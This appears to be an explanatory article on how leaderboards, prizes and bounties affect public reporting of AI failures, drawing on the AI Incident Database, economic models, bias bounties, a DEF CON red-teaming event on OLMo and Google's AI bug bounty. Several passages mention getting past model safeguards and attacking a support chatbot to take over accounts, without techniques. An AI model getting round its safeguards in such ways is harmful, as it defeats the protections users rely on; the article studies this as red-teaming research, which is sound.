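# Incentive effects of gamifying public reporting of AI failures

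## What is gamified reporting of AI failures?

Gamified reporting of AI failures is the use of points, ranks, badges, prizes or contests to get people to report cases in which an AI system went wrong. Several public projects collect such cases so that developers, regulators and researchers can learn from them. Most of these projects depend on people, usually unpaid, to send in links or write accounts, and a few reward them with a place on a leaderboard, cash or public credit. It is an open question whether those rewards improve the record or distort it.

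The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its founder, the machine learning researcher Sean McGregor, began work on it in late 2018. He modeled it on the aviation industry, which investigates and archives its accidents to avoid repeating them. McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that AI companies kept making the same mistakes because nobody had built a shared record. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, helped with the early work. The database opened to the public in November 2020, according to the AI Incident Database's *Blog*, and the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it.

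### Incidents, reports, flaws and vulnerabilities

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, real-world harm. For example, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a March 2026 incident in which a Waymo robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

A report is one submission or article describing an incident or a flaw, and a single incident can have many reports. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) give the example of a blocked ambulance, where the local news story and the regulator's later notice are two reports of one incident.

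A flaw is a repeatable defect in an AI system's behaviour, whether or not it has harmed anyone. For example, language models tend to invent court cases. This flaw led to an incident in April 2026, when the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated legal errors.

A vulnerability is a software defect that an attacker could exploit. For example, a customer-support chatbot has a vulnerability if an attacker can prompt it to give them access to someone else's account. Attackers reportedly used Meta's AI support bot to take over high-profile Instagram accounts in May 2026.

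These distinctions determine what a reporter can get credit for, and where. The AIID collects incidents, so its editors usually reject benchmark failures, errors that never left the test environment, and demonstrations of attacks that hurt nobody. They can still file a hazard that has not led to a harmful event separately as an "issue". Someone who wants to be paid for finding a flaw needs a bounty programme instead.

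### From submission to record

Anyone can submit to the AIID. In spring 2024 the home page had a box for pasting in a link. The full form asks for the source's title, author, dates and complete text. Each submission then waits in a publicly visible queue until an editor reviews it. The AIID tells people who are unsure whether an event qualifies to submit it anyway, so editors do nearly all of the screening.

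Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions. Is there a specific event, rather than a trend or a general worry? Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown? Did the system help cause the harm, meaning the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it? Was there harm, or a credible near miss? Does at least one source support the essentials?

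The fourth question takes the most judgement. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the event is a near miss. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually isn't a near miss, because the safeguard worked. A chatbot outage that annoys thousands of users falls outside the database unless somebody documents a worse consequence.

If the submission passes, the editor searches the existing records. If the event is already recorded, the editor adds the new source to that record as another report. Otherwise, the event gets a new incident number. When editors later find that two records cover the same event, they retire one number and redirect it to the other.

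The AIID records publicly documented allegations, and its editors do not rule on every factual claim, which is why so many of its titles contain the word "reportedly". An accepted report has an adequate published source, but acceptance does not establish that the event happened as described. A software company applies a higher standard when its engineers reproduce a bug before paying the person who reported it.

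Triage is the work of checking, sorting, and accepting or rejecting reports, and few people are available to do it. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor. It also lists two groups, at Georgetown University and the University of California, Irvine, that have gathered large numbers of incidents still awaiting entry. This suggests that the database is at least as short of editing capacity as it is of new reports.

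The AI Incident Database has nonetheless grown quickly. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) worked with a little over 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. By January 2026 the database held more than 5,000 reports, according to *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026). In mid-November 2026 the newest entry on its home page was number 1828, though the number of live incidents may be somewhat lower because duplicates have been retired.

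### The leaderboard

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a leaderboard that ranks submitters, authors and web domains, according to its *Apps and Summaries* page. The authors are the people who wrote the source articles, and the domains are the websites that published them. A journalist can therefore rank high without having heard of the database, so only the ranking of submitters can work as a reward for reporting.

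For submitters the site keeps three separate tallies. In mid-2026 the *About* page showed these leaders:

| Submitter | New incidents | Reports added to existing incidents | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Atherton | 902 | 1,011 | 3,336 |
| Anonymous | 156 | 244 | 934 |
| Khoa Lam | 93 | 230 | 417 |

The first two columns do not add up to the third, and the page does not explain the gap. The gap may exist because a new incident often comes with several reports.

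Contributions are very concentrated. The database's numbering stood somewhere between 1,470 and 1,618 at the time, so Atherton, the lead editor, had contributed more than half of all incidents. Second place is "Anonymous", which pools everyone who gave no name, and third is Lam, a former data editor. A volunteer who submits one incident a week would need more than seventeen years to reach Atherton's present total, so if the leaderboard motivates outsiders at all, it is unlikely to do so by offering them a chance of winning.

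The 934 reports in the anonymous row came from people who passed up the credit, or at least did not claim it, so a fair amount of reporting happens without any prospect of rank. The number of people who submitted them is unknown.

The tallies also give every entry the same weight. An AI name-reading system that skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony adds one to the count, and so does a deadly strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system was reportedly implicated. A second article about an event already in the database is credited in a separate column. Because the first column counts incidents, submitters could in principle raise their rank by splitting one scam campaign into a dozen events. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create records just to increase the number, but they present this rule as good record-keeping and do not mention the leaderboard.

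The leaderboard has become harder to find. In spring 2024 it had its own place on the home page of the AI Incident Database. The site menu, as on the *Contact and Follow* page, still had a "Submission Leaderboard" entry until about the middle of 2026. By November both were gone. The leaderboard is still listed among the site's summaries, next to a calendar of each submitter's daily contributions, and the home page still has a sentence about celebrating contributors there. The site gives no reason for the change.

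### Collectors with no game, and one with prizes

Ranks and prizes make sense only for some kinds of reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates mandatory reporting, which a regulation requires, from voluntary reporting and from what it calls citizen reporting, by the public, journalists and watchdog groups. A company that must report by law does not need a prize to do so, whereas citizen reporters have to want to report. They also have few places to report to, as CSET found only two citizen-reporting organisations actively capturing AI incidents when it surveyed the field.

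The AIAAIC repository, the main public collection of this kind besides the AIID, covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. It has no known leaderboard or prizes.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to pick AI incidents and hazards out of news articles, so its monitor has no submitters to reward. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* described an open submission process, to be added to the news feed, as still in development. In September 2026 the monitor held about 17,000 incidents and hazards, roughly nine times the AIID's count. The two totals measure different things, since the OECD also counts hazards and reserves the word "incident" for actual harm, but the comparison shows that a collector can reach a large volume without rewarding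 anybody.

CoreyAI's *The CVE for AI* is at the other end. It is the site of a small reporting project that takes its slogan from CVE, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The site advertises a monthly contest called the AI Disaster Olympics, in which the three best reporters win 300, 150 and 50 Australian dollars and the next seven get free subscriptions. Every valid submission earns a public credit, and every fifth submission earns a "Verified Contributor" badge. Bots may enter on the same terms as people.

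The rules reward different things. The cash goes to the "most impactful" incidents, which favours dramatic ones. The badge rule, as worded, counts submissions regardless of quality. A free account can file 100 reports a day through the project's programming interface, so on paper a bot could submit twenty times the badge threshold in a day. The site reports no results from past contests, so it is a good example of the design but provides no evidence about its effects.

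### Three rewards and four outcomes

CoreyAI's contest combines three rewards that work differently. *Rank* is a position relative to other people, so one reporter can rise only if another falls. *Money* is either a contest prize or a bounty, which is a payment for a report that the receiver accepts as valid. *Recognition* is credit without payment, such as a named award, a badge or a place on a list of contributors, and giving it to one person need not take it from another. The AIID offers no money, but it offers rank through its leaderboard and recognition through its *About* page, which thanks by name several people who have contributed large numbers of incidents. In December 2022 the AIID also announced plans to give public credit to companies that submit a response to incidents they were involved in.

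What a reward does to the record can be followed through four outcomes.

- *Volume* is how many reports arrive.
- *Validity* is how many of them are real. The validity rate is the share of submitted reports that reviewers accept.
- *Duplication* is how many repeat something already reported.
- *Coverage* is how well the reported failures represent all the failures that occur.

These measures can move in opposite directions, so an organiser who tracks only the number of reports may misjudge a contest. Suppose a project receives 100 reports a month, of which 60 are valid and 20 of those are duplicates, so it learns of 40 new failures. During a contest, it receives 200 reports in a month, of which 70 are valid and 28 of those are duplicates. The volume of reports and the work of triage have both doubled, and the validity rate has fallen from 60 to 35 percent, but the project learns of 42 new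 failures, only two more than before.

Coverage is the hardest of the four to observe, because nobody has a list of all AI failures to compare the record with, but distortion is sometimes visible anyway. Of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026, at least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around an election there led him to search the local press and work backwards, and he warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. One industrious contributor with a good idea produced this cluster without needing a reward, and it arguably improved coverage, since the international press had missed many of the cases.

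Leaderboards and medals are also unlikely to get companies to report failures they would rather keep private. Companies know the most about how their own systems fail, but McGregor argues that they keep quiet because a written record of harms could be used as evidence against them in court.

There is almost no direct evidence on whether the AIID's leaderboard changes anything. No published experiment appears to have varied it, for instance by showing it to some submitters and hiding it from others. Its removal from the menu in 2026 allows a crude before-and-after comparison. The database added about 49 incidents a month from May to July and about 60 a month from August to mid-November, so reporting did not collapse. But this is very weak evidence about volunteers, because the lead editor supplies most of the incidents and would presumably continue regardless, and some of each month's additions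 come from working through older news. Researchers have studied ranks, awards and payments much more closely among citizen scientists, Wikipedia editors and people who look for software bugs, so any argument about rewards for AI reporting has to rely partly on those findings.

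## How can a reward change what people report?

Rewards affect the record of AI failures by influencing whether people who notice a failure choose to report it. A simple model of that choice makes it easier to see what to look for in the evidence from citizen science, Wikipedia and bug bounties.

### One reporter's decision

Suppose a reporter believes that reviewers will accept a report as valid with probability p. Acceptance brings a reward R, rejection brings a penalty F, and writing the report costs c either way. The reporter's average gain is pR − (1 − p)F − c, and submitting makes sense if that is zero or more. Solving for p gives the lowest probability at which a report is worth sending:

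p* = (c + F) / (R + F)

For example, suppose a project pays $500 for a valid report, each report takes $50 worth of the reporter's time, and there is no penalty for an invalid one. The threshold is 50/500, or 0.10, so people submit anything they think has at least a one-in-ten chance of being valid. If an AI tool cuts the cost of writing a report to $5, the threshold drops to 0.01. Raising the bounty to $5,000 while reports still cost $50 would have the same effect, because without a penalty the threshold depends only on the ratio of cost to reward.

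How much harm this does depends on how many weak reports lie just below the old threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 possible reports, most of them poor:

| Possible reports | Chance that each is valid | Valid reports among them | Sent at threshold 0.10 | Sent at threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 | 40 | yes | yes |
| 150 | 0.2 | 30 | yes | yes |
| 800 | 0.02 | 16 | no | yes |

At a threshold of 0.10, the project receives 200 reports, of which 70 (35 percent) are valid. At 0.01, it receives all 1,000, of which 86 (8.6 percent) are valid. If triage takes an hour per report, finding each of the 16 extra valid reports takes 50 hours on average, compared with less than three hours for each of the first 70.

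Fifty hours may be worth spending to learn of a flaw that could kill someone, but most projects can't add hours. If reviewers have only 200 hours and take reports in the order they arrive, they will get through a fifth of them and find about 17 valid ones, down from 70. The bug bounty for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received a similar flood of reports.

A penalty of $50 for a rejected report would bring the threshold back to 0.10, since (5 + 50)/(500 + 50) = 0.10. In theory, the penalty is a better filter than the old cost of writing. A reporter with an 80 percent chance of being right would expect to gain $385, up from $350, because accurate reporters seldom pay the penalty, whereas everyone had to pay the writing cost.

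All this assumes that reporters know how likely they are to be right. Someone who believes a chatbot's claim that a bug is real may estimate p at 0.8 when it is closer to 0.02, and a threshold of 0.10 won't stop them from reporting it. A penalty then works only slowly, as they lose money until they learn to estimate p better or stop reporting.

Whether the reward depends on acceptance also matters. A badge like CoreyAI's is awarded whether or not the reports are valid, so p no longer affects the decision, and anyone who values the badge more than the effort of sending five reports has an incentive to submit whatever they have.

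The same model covers duplicate reports. Bug bounties pay only the first person to report a valid flaw (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, 2026), so p is the chance of being both right and first. If ten people spot the same flaw, and each is 80 percent sure of it and has a one-in-ten chance of being first, p is 0.08 for each of them. That is just under the old threshold of 0.10, so some of them would hold back. At a threshold of 0.01 all ten submit, and at least nine of the reports don't help the project unless it can use confirmation.

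The same logic applies to an incident leaderboard, even though it pays no money. Submitting a link to the AI Incident Database takes little time, and there is no obvious penalty if the link is rejected. The threshold for submitting should therefore be very low for anyone who values a place in the ranking. The model predicts more reports from these people, with a lower validity rate and more duplicates. How many people value the ranking is a separate question.

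### Effort follows the count

The threshold model treats a report as either valid or invalid. Real reports also differ in how much work went into them, and a leaderboard counts only part of that work. Holmstrom and Milgrom built an economic model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their main examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of whatever the tests measured. Both can happen in the model, because people put more effort into a task when it is rewarded, and if the tasks compete for the same hours, they take some of that effort from the others.

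Suppose an organiser can measure task 1 but not task 2. The best rate of reward for task 1 is then proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the organiser of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder one task gets as people put more effort into the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task gets as people do more of it. When the tasks compete for effort, C₁₂ is positive and the organiser should reward the measured task less than its value alone would suggest. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough in this case, the best reward is zero or negative. When doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the organiser should reward the measured task more.

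Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a builder renovating a house, where the owner can check whether the work is on time but not whether the builder is paying attention to detail. They prove that if careful work is essential and speed and care compete perfectly for the builder's attention, any bonus for speed leads the builder to drop care altogether. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

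The proof assumes that people will willingly do some work without a bonus, as volunteers do. It also assumes that they don't care how they divide that work, which is a poor description of volunteers. Someone who reports AI failures because they worry about them will probably not stop checking facts to earn one more point, so the real shift should be more gradual than the theorem implies.

The AIID's tallies don't count the time a submitter spends finding the original court filing, checking that an AI system was involved, or searching for an existing record of the same event. A case found in a small local newspaper also earns no extra credit. Multitask theory therefore predicts more entries with less work put into each, more duplicates, and a record skewed towards the incidents that are easiest to find.

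When tasks can be separated, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable ones to one person, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure ones to someone else. The AIID partly does this, since submitters supply links and editors check them.

Rewards also influence where people look. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) analysed 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for many companies. They describe the expected payoff of the next bug as the probability of finding it times the reward. As researchers find more bugs in a programme, rewards tend to rise, but the probability of another find falls faster, so researchers move on to newly launched programmes. Across all 35, the rate of discoveries fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At ten weeks, a programme's discovery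 rate would thus be about 40 percent of its rate at one week. Some programmes departed from this pattern, including Twitter's, where the rate stayed almost constant.

If AI reporting works similarly, people seeking rewards will focus mostly on newly released systems and leave older ones, such as a hiring algorithm that has run for years, largely unexamined. The comparison is loose, though, because an old AI system can keep producing new incidents indefinitely, while a software bug disappears once somebody fixes it.

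### Rewards and public spirit

People report to projects that offer no reward, sometimes anonymously. Someone who cared only about R would not, because when R is zero, no probability is high enough to make reporting worthwhile. These people must have other motives, and a reward may interfere with those.

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole (2006) assume that people do good deeds partly because they care about the cause, partly for the reward, and partly to look (or feel) like someone who cares about the cause. Onlookers can see the deed but not the person's reasons for it. Spending an evening documenting an AI failure is good evidence of public spirit when there is no reward, but it earns less respect when there is one, because the person may have done it for the money. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect.

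In the simplest version of the model, the weight that onlookers give to public spirit when they see a good deed is

ρ = 1 / (1 + θ²y²)

where y is the size of the reward and θ measures how much people vary in their appetite for money compared with how much they vary in public spirit. With θ equal to 1, the weight is 1 when there is no reward, 0.5 when y is 1 and 0.2 when y is 2. A reward therefore pulls in both directions, as it pays people more but takes away some of the credit they used to get. If people care enough about the credit, total contributions fall over a range of rewards and recover only when the reward becomes large.

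A reward also changes who contributes. It attracts people who like money and may put off people who were already contributing for the sake of the cause. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1973 finding by William Upton that paying for blood brought in new donors but reduced donations from regular unpaid donors.

The most striking evidence Bénabou and Tirole cite is an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52 percent of the women and 28 percent of the men agreed. When offered about $7, 30 percent of the women and 37 percent of the men agreed, though the change among men was not statistically significant. When people could give the money to a cancer charity, the women's rate returned to 53 percent. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women care more about appearing compassionate, but this is a guess made after the fact,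 and there were only about 40 people for each combination of sex and offer. Still, the recovery among women is hard to explain if payment simply makes people more willing.

Small rewards can be especially risky. In the model, the danger begins when a reward is just large enough to make a good deed profitable, because the deed then starts to look like a sign of greed. For people whose time is worth something, that amount is around the value of the time they give up, so it is not necessarily trivial. A 50-dollar prize for several evenings of reporting might be close to it.

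A leaderboard is different because it rewards people with visibility. In this model, publicity generally encourages good deeds, but with diminishing returns, because onlookers begin to suspect that people are doing them for show. When publicity is already high and people differ in how much they care about their image, the extra contributions grow only with the cube root of visibility, so making a leaderboard eight times as visible would double its effect. Under this model, the AIID's leaderboard should modestly increase reports, mostly from people who like to be seen, with little risk of driving others away.

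The AIID's anonymous reports suggest that public image is not every submitter's main motive. Bénabou and Tirole note that anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1 percent of charitable donations. The anonymous share of AIID reports is far higher, though some of those submitters may have just skipped an optional box.

### Who tries when rank is the prize

When rewards depend on rank, what a reporter gains from one more report depends on what everyone else has done. Lazear and Rosen (1981), who founded the economic theory of such contests, point out that a contestant's earnings depend on the order of finish, not the margin between contestants. An extra report is therefore worth the prize multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning it. That increase is close to zero for someone far behind or far ahead.

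In *Relative Performance Compensation, Contests, and Dynamic Incentives*, Casas-Arce and Martínez-Jerez (2009) studied sales contests that a commodities manufacturer ran among the independent retailers of its products. In 2002, 500 retailers entered eight regional contests, and each of the 50 winners received the equivalent of $3,000, about half the annual profit of a typical retailer. The firm gave each retailer an individual sales target so that big shops would not win automatically. It also told retailers their rank every month.

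The contests raised effort on average. Retailers who were winning eased off as their lead grew, while those behind tried harder to catch up and became discouraged only when the gap was very large. Effort was highest in the middle of the ranking. It was lower in contests with more entrants, even when the number of prizes per entrant stayed the same.

These retailers had a lot of money at stake, and the firm removed anyone who missed a monthly minimum, so only 91 of the 500 were still competing in the final round of 2002. Those who kept trying while they were behind were probably more determined than a casual volunteer would be.

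Casas-Arce and Martínez-Jerez also found some of the shifting that multitask theory predicts. Retailers earned one point for selling a basic product and five or nine for better ones, and they pushed customers towards the expensive products. But most of their extra effort went into reaching new customers, which the firm also wanted. A scoring rule can therefore work reasonably well if its points roughly match what the organiser values, but the AIID's leaderboard has no such weights.

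How often a contest restarts can also affect how hard people work. In *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, Klein and Schmutzler (2021) ran an experiment comparing a series of small prizes with one large prize that took past performance into account. The large prize produced more effort overall, as their theory predicted, though the difference was smaller than they expected. People who had fallen behind were intimidated when there was a single prize, but in the repeated contests they worked harder than the leaders.

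The AIID's leaderboard is an extreme case of a contest that never resets. Outsiders cannot reach first place, but someone who submits one new incident a week could match third place in just under two years, so rank might motivate a few committed people near that level. Contest theory predicts that rank will have no effect on nearly everyone else. CoreyAI's contest resets every month and rewards ten places, so it should do much more to keep people trying.

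### Crying wolf

Bad reports take time to check. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) describes how each extra report can also make all the others less informative, using the example of money laundering. Banks in the United States must report suspicious transactions, and regulators fine them for failing to report a transaction that later turns out to be criminal, but not for reporting an innocent one.

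In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and learn whether it looks suspicious. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate. If fines are too low, the bank doesn't monitor. With moderate fines, it monitors and reports only what looks suspicious. If fines are too high, it reports everything to be safe, and the government learns nothing from the reports.

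More reports can mean less information, as Takáts (2011) summarises it in the journal version. In an invented example, suppose 5 percent of transactions are criminal and the bank judges 90 percent of them correctly. If it reports only suspicious transactions, 32 percent of its reports concern real crimes. If it reports everything, the figure falls to 5 percent, which the government would have known without any reports.

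The bank is fined for silence, whereas a leaderboard rewards speaking up, but the bank's decision has the same form as the reporter's. The bank files when the chance of crime, times the chance that investigators find it, times the fine, exceeds the cost of filing. Avoiding the fine takes the place of winning a reward. Cheaper filing lowers the chance of crime at which the bank files, just as easier reporting lowers the reporter's threshold.

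Takáts also shows that if filing is cheap enough, no fine works, because any fine high enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. With the numbers above, a good outcome is possible only if monitoring costs at most 7.6 times as much as filing. That limit is $380 if filing costs $50, but only $38 if filing costs $5. The proposed remedy is a fee for each report, which would make the bank consider how much each report reduces the value of the others.

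The evidence from banking is mixed. In the United States, fines rose steeply from the late 1990s, and the number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year in 1997–2000 and about 45,000 a year in 2001–2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the model, but prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, especially after the attacks of September 2001.

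Two studies of suspicious transaction reports by Italian banks disagree. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) examines reports from 2009 to 2012, after Italy had told banks to use more of their own judgement, and concludes that bankers were probably over-reporting. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares banks before and after inspections and finds that inspected banks filed more reports, and not only low-quality ones.

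Gara and colleagues have more direct evidence because they used the authorities' data on the quality of reports, while dalla Pellegrina and colleagues had to infer part of the error rate from their model. But the finding about inspections need not contradict Takáts. If a bank has been monitoring too little, pressure should lead it to file more and better reports. The quality should fall only when the pressure becomes excessive.

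The crying-wolf model predicts that an incident leaderboard would cause harm mainly in the queue of submissions awaiting review. An AIID editor can read the source and reject a weak case, unlike an overworked investigator who has only a bare report of suspicion, so many extra submissions would not necessarily make the published database less informative. They would if hurried editors let weak cases through, or if researchers used the raw number of submissions to measure how often AI fails.

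### Where the predictions conflict

The models' predictions differ most for small cash rewards. The threshold model predicts more reports, while Bénabou and Tirole's model allows for fewer. Which is right probably depends on who already reports. A token payment is a large risk for a project that relies on a few dozen committed volunteers, but almost no risk for a new project that has none. The total number of reports can hide the loss of regular contributors if newcomers replace them, so an organiser who introduces prizes should track whether the regulars stay.

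Contest theory implies that an organiser can motivate more people by restarting the leaderboard every month and keeping the groups small. But multitask theory implies that the harder people compete, the more effort they shift towards whatever the leaderboard counts. The AIID's leaderboard is so lopsided that it probably motivates very few people and so does little to distort what they report.

Maillart and colleagues found that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a given programme, so a programme needs a large crowd. The retailers, however, each tried less hard in larger contests, although total effort can still rise with more entrants. A project that needs both a large crowd and hard work from each participant would do better to pay for each valid report than to offer a few prizes.

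Penalties and fees work well in the threshold model and in Takáts's model, but in both the reporter is assumed to have a lot to gain or lose. A volunteer may value having a report accepted at, say, $10. With a writing cost of $5 and no penalty, the threshold is 0.5. The $50 penalty that worked well with the $500 bounty would raise it to 0.92. Such volunteers would then send none of the 1,000 possible reports in the earlier example, not even the 50 that are very likely to be right.

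## What have bounties and contests for AI failures produced?

Bounties and contests have found real AI failures, but most of these programmes were small and short, and their organisers published little about the results. Nobody appears to have run the same programme with and without a reward, so it is unclear how much of what paid reporters sent in they would have sent for free. The evidence is more informative about triage, because organisers repeatedly struggled to decide whether a reported failure was real.

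### Bias bounties

A bias bounty pays outsiders to find unfair behaviour in an AI system. Twitter ran the first known one in 2021, a year after many users had complained that its image-cropping tool was racially biased. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes the rules. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter, and entrants had one week. They had to submit a written account of the harm, code that reproduced it, and their own score for the finding under Twitter's rubric. Twitter excluded the most obvious duplicates by requiring findings to go well beyond the analysis it had already published.

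Four judges gave each entry points for the type of harm, with more for bias in ordinary photos than for harms that required a doctored image. They multiplied the points by factors such as severity, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence. The Algorithmic Justice League, a non-profit that studies harms from AI, objected that counting the people affected discourages anyone from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. Because the factors multiply, a severe harm to a small group can score lower than a mild harm to a large one.

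Twitter's public bias bounty awarded five prizes totalling $7,000, half of it for first place, and about 25 other participants won nothing. The organisers later said that entries covered many kinds of bias besides race and gender. It is harder to say what the contest fixed, because Twitter had withdrawn part of the tool before the contest began. Twitter did not publish the winners' scores and has not held another such bounty.

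Kucenko and colleagues searched for similar programmes in November 2024 and found five, all run by American organisations:

| Organiser | Year | Who could enter | Task | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Anyone with a HackerOne account | Find harms in an image-cropping tool | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit | 2022 | No known restrictions | Build a model that labels faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age | $16,000 |
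| US Department of Defense | 2024 | The public in the United States | Find biased answers from a language model | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company | 2024 | Selected security researchers | Find biases in a client's model | Depends on the bias found |
| Humane Intelligence, a non-profit | 2024 | Mostly open | Three challenges, ranging from writing test prompts to recommending sites for planting trees | About $10,000 per challenge |

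Not all of these contests asked people to report failures in an existing model. Contestants in the Bias Buccaneers' challenge built a new model instead, as did many of Humane Intelligence's contestants. The beginners' part of Humane Intelligence's first challenge was closer to failure reporting. Contestants wrote prompts that made a language model produce false, biased or misleading output, and staff scored them on how many prompts worked and how varied those prompts were. Scoring variety is a sensible precaution, because counting only successes would encourage people to submit the same failure many times.

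The Department of Defense paid its top three contestants $9,000, $5,000 and $2,000, and paid $250 to everyone who passed a qualifying stage. That left $8,000 of the prize pool for qualifiers, enough for 32 people. A small payment that does not depend on rank should keep people trying even if they are unlikely to win. The winner, Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, showed that the model being tested discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men.

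Little seems to have followed from these programmes. Kucenko and colleagues found no announced winners for the Bias Buccaneers' challenge and no evidence of a second Defense Department bounty that officials had promised. When they published their survey in October 2025, Twitter was the only company they knew of that had run a bias bounty on its own product, although the research firm Forrester had predicted that many major companies would offer them in 2022.

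### Paying for flaws at DEF CON

The best-documented exercise took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and targeted OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days and sent in 200 flaw reports. The organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The paper's lead author, Sean McGregor, also founded the AI Incident Database.

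The organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that contradicted the model's documentation, and they deliberately wrote documentation that promised too much. Judges from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, assessed whether each reported problem mattered, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the documentation.

Every report was a small scientific argument that somebody had to review, so the judges ran quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. They sent most submissions back at the first stage, usually because the reporter had shown one example of a known type of failure rather than a systematic flaw.

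This distinction matters more for language models than for ordinary software. If a developer states that a model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests, a single harmful answer is consistent with that claim. To show a flaw, a reporter would have to find a type of harmful request that the model answers much more than 1 percent of the time, which takes many trials and some statistics. Most hackers at the event had never had to produce such evidence.

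During the first day, the judges changed the rewards to $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic flaw because participants were getting frustrated. The $50 reward kept people participating, but it also brought in many single examples of users getting past the model's safeguards, which were easy to mass-produce. By the end of the day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for those. The threshold model predicts this result when reports take little effort to write.

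McGregor and colleagues nonetheless recommend keeping some reward for single examples, with limits. They describe a security engineer who began by submitting single examples and complained when the judges rejected them, then again when the $50 payments ended. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic flaws. He won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, leaving with a total of $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. They believe he would have given up without the early payments. But he also had judges in the same room who were willing to coach him, which an online programme with thousands of reporters could not easily offer.

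The event logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide cases where the model behaved well. Even so, spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. McGregor and colleagues suggest filtering future reporters by their track record, as Bugcrowd does for its commercial clients. They also suggest a public leaderboard of successful reports, and perhaps unsuccessful ones, to show newcomers what a good report looks like and reduce duplicates. The AIID's leaderboard ranks people instead of reports, so new submitters can learn much less from it.

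Most participants tried to get past OLMo's safeguards, as one would expect at a hacker conference, and few tested ordinary uses. One of those few, a policy researcher, noticed that the documentation implied OLMo was suitable for legal advice. The model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the organisers changed the documentation to exclude this use.

McGregor and colleagues argue that the change makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two incidents in the AIID, in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases a chatbot had made up. This seems optimistic, because the model still gave legal advice after the change, and a lawyer who does not check citations may not read the documentation either. While processing reports, the judges also discovered that the safety filter had a more permissive setting than they expected, and the developers received examples of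 unfamiliar attacks they could use to improve later versions.

### What companies pay for

Google has paid far more for AI flaws than any bias bounty has. In April 2025 it invited researchers to an AI event in Tokyo, which produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is more than $5,000 per report, compared with $37 at DEF CON. The difference probably reflects who took part as well as what they found, since Google chose its participants and DEF CON accepted anyone who walked in.

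In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws from its general programme for abuse to a dedicated one. The new programme paid $390,000 in its first months, and Google paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities in all of 2025, according to heise's news report *Google*. The four bias bounties with published prizes offered about $77,000 in total. Google's review of the year counts reports and payments but not how many AI reports led to a fix, so the payments are a poor measure of how much safer the products became.

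The new programme also defines its scope more clearly. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, tell researchers to report content-based safety concerns through the in-product feedback feature instead of the bounty. They explain that the feature records details, such as the user's context and the model version, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

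Google's rule addresses much the same problem the DEF CON judges faced. A single bad answer is usually evidence of how a model behaves in general, and an engineer cannot patch it like a security hole in a login page. The rule probably saves a lot of triage, but it gives skilled reporters who could find either a security hole or a pattern of dangerous medical advice a financial reason to look for the hole. In-product feedback also leaves no public record that would show what was missed.

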